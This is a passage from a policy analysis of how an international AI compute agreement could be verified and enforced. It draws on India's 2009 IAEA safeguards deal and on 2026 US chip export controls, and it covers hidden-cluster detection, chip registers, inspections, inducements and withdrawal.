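Electricity records could reveal a hidden AI cluster because it can run at a steady load around the clock, whereas offices use less power at night. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories also use power steadily, however. Koopmanschap and Barten cited an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough to investigate one by one. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, along with millions of other commercial customers of similar size. The method fails if a state orders the electricity company to falsify its records or if the site has its own generators.

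Spending can also reveal a hidden site. At Epoch AI's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the computing equipment for a 10-megawatt site costs about $380 million, and for a 100-megawatt site about $3.8 billion. A company would find it hard to hide sums like these from its auditors and lenders, but a large country's secret military budget could cover the smaller one without much trouble. Only two of the eight AI treaty and verification proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include financial intelligence.

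Chip sales are a more promising source because few companies make the parts. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all the advanced logic chips, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the high-speed memory that AI chips need. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, proposes that inspectors spot-check sales records. It argues that even a classified government project will probably have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point.

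Existing records cover most chips. Of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's sales data, analysts can assign 15.7 million to a particular company. They attribute about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China as a whole and the rest to a mixture of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten thought better records could identify many of these owners too, leaving about a million chips unexplained, which would be enough for 27 simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each.

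Smuggling makes the records less reliable. If smugglers diverted only half a per cent of the 20.2 million, they would have 101,000, enough to complete a 10²⁶ run in about 33 days. Customs officers see a shipment's papers, but the first buyer may be a shell company that resells the chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argued that the United States needs "know your customer" rules to learn how buyers get around its export controls. These rules would make sellers and cloud companies identify who is really using the chips.

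Chips made in China are a separate problem because foreign companies don't hold the sales records. A shortage of high-speed memory limits their production for now. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output. That would still be a very large number of chips, and as Chinese factories make more of their own memory, foreign suppliers' records will be less useful for estimating Huawei's production.

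### Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies

A large secret cluster needs builders, electricians, technicians and researchers, and any of them might report it. Suppose each person who knows about it has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, and they decide independently. The chance of at least one report that year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87 per cent, if 200 people know, and 18 per cent if 20 do. A government would try to keep the group small, choose loyal staff and tell most workers a cover story, so the real chances could be much lower.

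People can reveal things that photographs don't show, as the Iraqi defector did. An AI agreement could offer informants money and a safe place to live, and protect their families where possible. If several well-known AI researchers stopped publishing at the same time, inspectors could also ask where they had gone.

Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit informants and break into computer networks without the other state's permission. Baker and colleagues warned that these methods are more adversarial and that outsiders find the results hard to check. An agency may refuse to show its evidence to avoid exposing an informant. It may also be wrong. In March 2003 the IAEA announced that documents supposedly showing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries. An AI inspectorate should therefore treat a government's tip as a reason to look at a site, and reach its own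 conclusion there.

### Training spread over many small sites

A state could split a training run across many small sites instead of building a large one. Fifty sites with 1,000 H100s each would have 50,000 chips, and each site would draw about 1 megawatt and look much like a supermarket from above. At full efficiency, they could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 66 days, or in 132 days if splitting the work wasted half their time.

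Communication between sites is difficult because in ordinary training all the chips exchange their results after every step, often within seconds, which requires very fast links. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a long time before the sites combine their changes. With a two-terabyte model, a site that exchanged its results every 12 hours would send about 528 terabytes in 132 days, but would use a 10-gigabit-per-second line for less than an hour a day. An intelligence agency might notice fifty buildings sending the same amount of data at the same times, but the owner could stagger or disguise the traffic.

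Having more sites also gives inspectors more chances to find one. If each of the fifty had a 5 per cent chance of being found, independently of the others, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92 per cent. Inspectors could then follow its cables and purchase records to the rest. The owner would also need technicians at fifty places instead of one, though many of them wouldn't need to know what the chips were doing.

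Spreading chips across many sites doesn't reduce the number a violator has to obtain, so fifty thousand hidden chips leave the same gap in the sales records whether they sit in one building or fifty. As smaller sites become more useful for training, inspectors will have to rely more on tracking chips and less on looking for buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten warned that distributed training might eventually work on consumer graphics cards, which would be far harder to track because manufacturers sell them to the general public.

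### A register, a ban and a right to visit

An AI agreement would need three things that India's lacks. The first is a register that records the serial number, owner and building of every AI chip above a certain performance level, from manufacture to destruction. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include some form of register. Baker and colleagues noted that declaring who owns chips reveals much less than declaring what the chips are doing, so governments might accept a register before they accept inspection.

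New chips would be fairly easy to register because so few factories make them. Registering the millions already sold would be harder. States would have to declare theirs when they joined, and the other parties would compare the totals with past sales. If every new chip then went into the register, a hidden stock could no longer grow. Its share of the world's computing power would shrink each year, but it would remain dangerous. If better methods each year halved the computing needed to train a given model, a hidden 10,000-chip site that needs 11 months to train a forbidden model today would need less than three months two years later.

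The second is a ban on unregistered clusters, so that finding one would prove a violation. A state could still register a military cluster and claim that it is exempt from inspection. The draft treaty would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Satellites can't find clusters anywhere near that small, so below about 10 megawatts the ban would depend mostly on the register and on informants.

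The third is a right to visit a suspected site. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the strongest version in a global treaty. Any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the inspected state may not refuse. Only a three-quarters vote of the treaty's executive council can stop it. No member has ever demanded one, partly because a failed search would embarrass the accuser. An AI inspectorate should therefore be able to start a visit itself, as the IAEA can under the Model Additional Protocol.

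Speed would matter more than in nuclear inspections. Ten thousand H100s come in about 1,250 servers weighing some 160 tonnes. A determined owner could truck them away within a day or two, and they would leave no residue comparable to uranium dust. Inspectors who arrived late might find empty racks, a substation and cooling towers, and an owner who claimed to have gone out of business. They would need the right to watch the exits from the moment they asked for access, and satellites could photograph the site until they were let in.

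Inspectors visiting a building would only have to establish whether it held a large number of AI chips, so the owner could cover other equipment and keep the contents of the computers secret. At a sensitive military building, they might begin by measuring its electricity use from outside. If the building used less than 1 megawatt, it could not be running more than about 1,000 H100s. The owner might have switched some chips off, but inspectors could make that harder by leaving a sealed meter in place for a few months.

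Inspectors will often find something ambiguous. Baker and colleagues suggested a series of increasingly burdensome responses: asking for clarification, running a focused investigation, demanding more intrusive checks, and asking the owner to pause a cluster temporarily. They also suggested that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as itself a violation. Under that rule, a state could still keep inspectors out of an unregistered building, but only by openly breaching the agreement.

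## What the declaring party gains, and how it can leave or be held to account

Turning inspectors away hurts a state only if it has something to lose. India accepted inspection mainly to get fuel. According to the World Nuclear Association, the nuclear industry's trade body, India's power reactors averaged 40 per cent of capacity in 2008 because uranium was scarce. The preamble of the 2009 agreement, published by the IAEA, describes access to the international fuel market as "an essential basis" of India's consent to safeguards.

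### What India received

India arranged to receive the benefits before it had to meet its own obligations. Under paragraph 13 of the new agreement, it had to file its declaration of civilian facilities only once it had determined that the right conditions were in place. Russia signed a uranium contract in February 2009, and 300 tonnes of uranium arrived from France in June. India's first letters listing reactors under the agreement reached the IAEA in October.

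The World Nuclear Association gives these figures for the main contracts. Some are for finished fuel pellets and others for uranium concentrate, so they can't simply be added together.

| Supplier | Signed or delivered | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| TVEL, Russia | February 2009 | 2,000 tonnes of natural uranium pellets over ten years, and 58 tonnes of enriched pellets |
| Areva, France | June 2009 | 300 tonnes |
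| Kazatomprom, Kazakhstan | April 2011 | 2,100 tonnes by 2014 |
| Navoi, Uzbekistan | August 2014 | 2,000 tonnes by 2018 |
| Cameco, Canada | April 2015 | 3,200 tonnes by 2020 |
| Kazatomprom, Kazakhstan | 2015 | 5,000 tonnes over four years |

In the financial year 2016–17 alone India imported 3,345 tonnes. Its own mines had produced 385 tonnes in 2015.

Only inspected reactors could use imported fuel, so India had a reason to put each reactor on the inspection list. Rajasthan 5 started up on Russian fuel in November 2009, a month after India listed it. Kaiga 4, a reactor of the same design that India kept off the list, had to wait for domestic uranium and started up a year later, about 30 months behind schedule.

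India also gained international standing. *India and the Nuclear High Road* (Rajiv, 2019), a study from a New Delhi defence institute, counts 13 nuclear cooperation agreements that India signed between September 2008 and April 2017. India joined three of the four main export control groups, which cover missiles, conventional arms, and chemical and biological weapons. The fourth, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, had not admitted India by July 2019.

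### What the suppliers received

Uranium producers did well, with the Russian contract for natural uranium worth $780 million, but reactor builders mostly did not. In 2009 India's state nuclear company was aiming for 60 gigawatts of capacity by 2032, including 40 from the type of reactor that foreign companies sell. The country had 8.8 gigawatts in April 2026.

Russia is building four more reactors at Kudankulam, where it has already supplied two. But the first two of the four come under its 1988 agreement with India, so India might have got them without the suppliers' waiver. French plans for six reactors at Jaitapur and American plans for six at Kovvada stalled over a 2010 Indian law that let a plant's operator seek compensation from its suppliers after an accident, for up to 80 years after the plant started up. GE Hitachi, an American-Japanese reactor builder, refused in 2015 to invest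 until India changed the law. The SHANTI Act replaced it in December 2025, but the World Nuclear Association's 2026 list of Indian reactors under construction includes no American or French design. The United States has so far built nothing under the deal, although it did most of the diplomatic work for it.

Governments also wanted promises about India's conduct. In the Separation Plan, India's Ministry of External Affairs listed a continued halt to nuclear tests, stricter export controls, and a policy of not giving enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries that lack it. The ministry described these commitments as already fulfilled, so the deal may have changed India's behaviour less than the list suggests.

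### "In perpetuity" and "corrective measures"

India's promise of permanent safeguards follows a list of American assurances about fuel. The United States would write supply assurances into its agreement with India, help India seek a fuel agreement with the IAEA, and support a strategic fuel reserve to last for the lifetime of India's reactors. If supplies still failed, the two governments would call together friendly suppliers such as Russia, France and Britain. "Taking this into account", the ministry wrote, India would place its civilian facilities under safeguards in perpetuity. An Indian government could therefore argue that its commitment to inspection lasts only as long as the fuel supply does.

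The 2009 agreement doesn't contain the word "perpetuity". Its preamble says that India may take "corrective measures" to keep its civilian reactors running if foreign fuel supplies are disrupted, but the agreement doesn't define these measures. Some possible measures are harmless. India could draw on its reserve, buy from another country, or load domestic uranium into the listed reactors. Loading domestic uranium would put more material under safeguards, because the agreement covers anything a listed reactor uses.

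Critics feared that India would instead use the clause to withdraw reactors from inspection. In *A Nonproliferation Disaster*, Dhanapala and Kimball (2008) warned that India might do this after a fuel cut-off, even if it had provoked the cut-off by testing a nuclear weapon. Dhanapala was a former UN under-secretary-general for disarmament, and Kimball directed the Arms Control Association. They urged the IAEA's Board to get the phrase clarified before it voted. The Board approved the agreement three weeks later with the phrase still undefined.

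The numbered paragraphs count strongly against the reading they feared. Under paragraph 32, safeguards on a facility end only after India and the IAEA have jointly determined that it is no longer usable for relevant nuclear work. Under paragraph 109, the agreement lasts until safeguards have ended on every item or both parties agree to terminate it. India has no right to withdraw on its own. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is looser, since any member may leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Lawyers use a preamble to interpret an agreement's terms, but they would not normally let a vague phrase in it override two specific paragraphs.

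Rajasthan 1 shows how hard it is to take a facility off the list. The reactor has been shut down since 2004, but India listed it in 2009 and it was still on the IAEA's list in August 2020.

In 2018 a member of India's parliament asked how the country would leave international safeguards in the national interest. The Department of Atomic Energy replied that the agreement had "adequate provisions for termination" of safeguards for a nuclear facility. The agreement does allow safeguards to end on a worn-out reactor, but it gives India no way to end them by choice on a working one.

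If a future government wanted to leave anyway, it could cite the preamble. It could also build a case using paragraph 52(c), which requires India to report any disruption at a listed facility caused by a breach of its supply arrangements. The IAEA would then have India's complaint on file, though the paragraph attaches no consequence to it. An AI agreement should avoid this ambiguity by listing what a state may do if its supplier stops delivering, and by stating that the state may not end inspection.

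### What follows a breach

The agreement's procedure for a suspected breach has four steps.

1. If a question comes up, the Agency must let India clarify it before drawing any conclusion (paragraph 106).
2. Either side can ask for consultations, and they try to settle a dispute by negotiation. India may take the question to the IAEA's Board, which must invite it to the discussion (paragraph 105).
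3. If the Board finds that India has not complied, it calls on India to put things right "forthwith" and makes whatever reports it considers appropriate (paragraph 103).
4. If India doesn't fully do so within "a reasonable time", the Board may use the other measures in the IAEA's Statute. These include suspending assistance, asking for the return of supplied material and equipment, and suspending a member's rights.

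None of the steps has a deadline in days. The Board can also report a breach to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members could veto a penalty. The Board has never used the procedure against India under this agreement, so nobody knows how it would treat a country that buys fuel from several of its members.

If India tested a bomb made from uninspected plutonium, the test would not even start the procedure, because it would break no term of the agreement. Any punishment would have to come from the suppliers. In August 2008, Squassoni, then at the Carnegie Endowment, objected in *All Eyes on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* that the group's draft waiver did not cut off supply after a test or link supply to India's other promises. Squassoni argued that India should have no objection to a test condition if it was serious about its testing moratorium. India gave the group assurances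 about testing, and the group then granted what the World Nuclear Association calls a "clean waiver".

Even a firm cut-off of uranium supplies might not affect India's reactors for years. The nine working heavy-water reactors on the original list, each of about 200 megawatts, together need roughly 290 tonnes of uranium a year. The imports of 2016–17 contained about 2,800 tonnes of uranium, enough to run all nine for almost ten years if India had stored it. Dhanapala and Kimball objected to the strategic reserve for this reason, and pointed out that it contradicted a provision that Senator Barack Obama wrote into the 2006 American law.

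Suppliers have more leverage over the Russian-built reactors at Kudankulam, which need enriched uranium. India's enrichment plant cannot produce enough even for the two small reactors at Tarapur.

### Whether partial inspection was worth the price

Dhanapala and Kimball thought inspecting a few more reactors had no serious value while India kept making weapons material elsewhere. In their view, the deal gave India trade privileges that other countries had earned by giving up nuclear weapons, and it divided the world into "good" and "bad" proliferators. It also broke with the principle, endorsed by the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995, of supplying only countries that accept inspection of all their nuclear material. Squassoni feared that the deal would shift the non-proliferation mainstream towards India instead of bringing India into it.

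Defenders compared the deal with no new inspections at all. According to the World Nuclear Association, the IAEA greeted it as "a creative break with the past", and India accepted much tighter controls than other nuclear-armed states and more restrictions than many in its parliament wanted. Inspection did expand, from four Indian power reactors under safeguards in 2006 to at least 20 by 2020.

Both sides can be right because they were judging different effects of the deal. The inspections made it harder to misuse the listed reactors. The critics were mostly concerned with what other countries would conclude from the exception, and Pakistan's response supports them on that point. Pakistan asked for a similar deal, and the United States refused. China went on building reactors in Pakistan, arguing that it had promised them before it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004.

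India applied to join the group in May 2016, and Pakistan applied about a week later. The group decides by consensus, and China has refused to consider India until there are common criteria for all applicants outside the treaty. Once admitted, India could block Pakistan in the same way, which gives Pakistan's friends a further reason to resist admitting India first. Rajiv, who is more sympathetic to India, also describes significant opposition to its bid.

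The first AI agreement of this kind would probably set a precedent too. If one state obtained advanced chips while keeping 300,000 H100-equivalents outside inspection, and four more states then demanded the same terms, the five together could exclude 1.5 million. The supplier should decide before the first deal whether it could accept five such deals.

### Chips as the inducement

For a state that can't make enough advanced AI chips, foreign chips are the obvious counterpart of uranium. The United States controls much of the access to them, and its rules changed repeatedly during 2026.

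In January the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips. At the end of May the bureau confirmed that licence requirements depend on where a company is headquartered. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explained that a Chinese company's subsidiary therefore needs a licence wherever it operates.

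On 19 November a further rule extended the controls to remote access. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a licence requirement for chips going to any data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits it handles in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

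Congress was close to going further in early December. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that congressional leaders had agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Congress would also get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
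- The Chip Security Act would require tracking of exported chips.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of machines for making chips.

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures, which were not yet law, on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). At a hearing that day, he said the door to advanced chips for China "must be slammed shut" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with the company's chips into China.

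An American president could therefore offer China very little at present. Even the permitted trade has shrunk, since Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under licence. The United States would have to loosen its export controls before it could trade chips for inspection, much as it had to change its nuclear trade laws for India. China would also have reason to doubt any offer that Congress could block within 30 days. But a ban can be useful in a negotiation, because the United States could offer to lift it in return for inspection. India's fuel shortage gave the United States similar bargaining power.

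The offer would be more plausible for a friendly state that wants to host large data centres. In 2024 the United States created a scheme that let approved foreign data centres receive chips under a general authorisation instead of many separate licences. The data centres first had to meet strict security requirements (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*), and the host government had to assure Washington that the technology would be safe and secure (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). This scheme is the closest existing precedent for a declared AI site. Its rules protect American technology from theft and diversion, so a treaty would have to add limits on what the site may train.

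States could also agree to inspect each other's sites. If one opened sites with 700,000 H100-equivalents, the other could open sites with the same capacity, and neither would have to sell chips to a rival. In India's deal, by contrast, the "reciprocal actions" that the Separation Plan asked of the United States were changes to American trade rules, and Indian inspectors gained no access to American plants. Mutual inspection has the advantage that either state can withdraw the other's access at any time. But if one stopped admitting inspectors, the other would have to either accept this or close its own sites, which would leave both knowing less.

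### What a supplier can still withhold

Cutting off supply would have little effect on chips already delivered. At the failure rate of 0.45 per cent a year mentioned earlier, a site that received 100,000 chips would still have about 97,800 working chips after five years. Wear might raise the rate, but a supplier can't count on that.

American regulators have run into this problem too. Their May guidance allowed genuine data-centre operators to go on using chips they already had "until further notice", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The stricter November rule gives data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Those that don't get one will "face future export restrictions". The threat is to withhold future chips, so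 a company that already has all the chips it needs could ignore it.

The threat of losing access to new chips matters to owners who want to stay near the frontier, because they have to keep buying them. It matters much less to a state that wants to train one forbidden model of a fixed size. A site with 100,000 H100s could still complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 33 days if nobody sold it another chip.

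Suppliers could keep more leverage by delivering in stages. Suppose they promise 100,000 chips in ten monthly batches, each conditional on a clean inspection, and the state values a breach as much as three batches. The state has reason to comply while more than three batches remain. After the seventh delivery, it would have 70,000 chips and could cheat at no net loss. A rolling contract with at least four batches always outstanding would avoid this, but the state's stock of chips would keep growing, and so might the value of a breach.

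Renting computing power would work more like supplying fuel. The chips would stay in the supplier's country, and the supplier could end access within minutes. The November rule already treats remote access as something to license. However, the customer would have to let a foreign company run its work, and would worry about a cut-off as India did. It might ask for its own strategic reserve. Suppliers should refuse, because stored chips need only a building and power to run, whereas stored uranium can't make a bomb without a reactor and a reprocessing plant. If suppliers had to agree to a reserve, inspectors should keep the chips under seal.

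Servicing is another source of continuing leverage. Under the MATCH Act, companies such as the Dutch firm ASML would need American permission to service restricted chip-making machines in China. A factory that depends on foreign engineers and spare parts resembles a reactor more closely than a data centre does. If the parties made servicing conditional on inspection, a state that left the agreement would gradually lose some of its ability to make new chips, though its existing chips would still work.

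A supplier could also ask for a deposit. At the earlier figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, the equipment for a 100,000-chip site costs about $3.8 billion. A state could place a quarter of that, $950 million, with a bank in a third country and get it back as inspectors confirmed that the chips had been retired. A rich government might forfeit the money for a military advantage, so a deposit would work better with companies and smaller states.

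India insisted on access to fuel from companies in several nations, which made it less vulnerable to a cut-off by any one of them. Far fewer companies can supply advanced AI chips, so a cut-off would be harder to get around, at least until Chinese manufacturers can export in large numbers.

### How quickly a cluster could leave

An owner could take a declared cluster out of inspection in an afternoon, without moving any chips, by locking the doors and disconnecting the monitors. A site with 100,000 H100s could then do about 3 per cent of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run each day.

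If an AI agreement allowed withdrawal, it should require notice and keep inspectors on site during the notice period. With three months' notice, as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, other governments would have 90 days of continued monitoring and then another 33 before the site could finish a forbidden run. If the state switched off the cameras without notice, other governments would have only the 33 days.

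Supplied chips should stay under inspection even after a state leaves the arrangement. India's agreement treats imported material similarly, and the November chip rule is also meant to cover changes of use after export, even if the current holder took no part in the original sale. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about earlier deployments contestable, and foreign courts may not enforce them. A treaty would give the same obligation a firmer basis because the importing state would have accepted it in advance.

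India's open-ended procedure for breaches would be much too slow for an AI agreement. Even if the agreement gave the owner 24 hours to restore a lost camera feed, the state five days to explain, and the governing board ten days to decide, the process could take 16 days. In that time, a 100,000-chip site could do almost half of the forbidden run, and three linked sites of that size could finish it in 11 days. The first response therefore has to come before the board decides. The agreement could automatically suspend deliveries and rented access after 24 hours without monitoring, and give inspectors the right to enter immediately. A technical fault would sometimes trigger these measures, so the parties would need to restore supply just as quickly when inspectors found nothing wrong.

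### Inducements for companies

A government could offer a company import licences, public contracts or lighter regulation for declaring its clusters. For example, a regulator could accept an international inspector's report in place of part of its own audit. Unlike a state, a company can't veto a penalty, and the government that grants a licence can revoke it. But officials may hesitate to punish a company that the army or the economy depends on.

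The chip maker can set conditions too. Faisal reported that Nvidia announced a new requirement on 30 November for specialised AI cloud companies abroad to run its Fleet Intelligence program, which can track chips so that the American government can audit them. Two weeks earlier, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) had relayed a congressman's account that Nvidia's representatives thought the tracking in the Chip Security Act was technically possible. The semiconductor industry's association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called it "potentially infeasible". A condition of sale can take effect faster than a treaty, but the seller can drop it when a competitor offers chips without one.

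A company could leave the agreement by selling a declared cluster, moving its most sensitive training to a subsidiary abroad, or letting its licence lapse once it had enough hardware. The agreement should bind any buyer of the cluster, and licences should cover every site a company controls, so that it can't keep the benefits of one declared site while training elsewhere. But if a company's government asked it to stop cooperating with the inspectors, it would probably comply, and the other parties would have to hold that government responsible.
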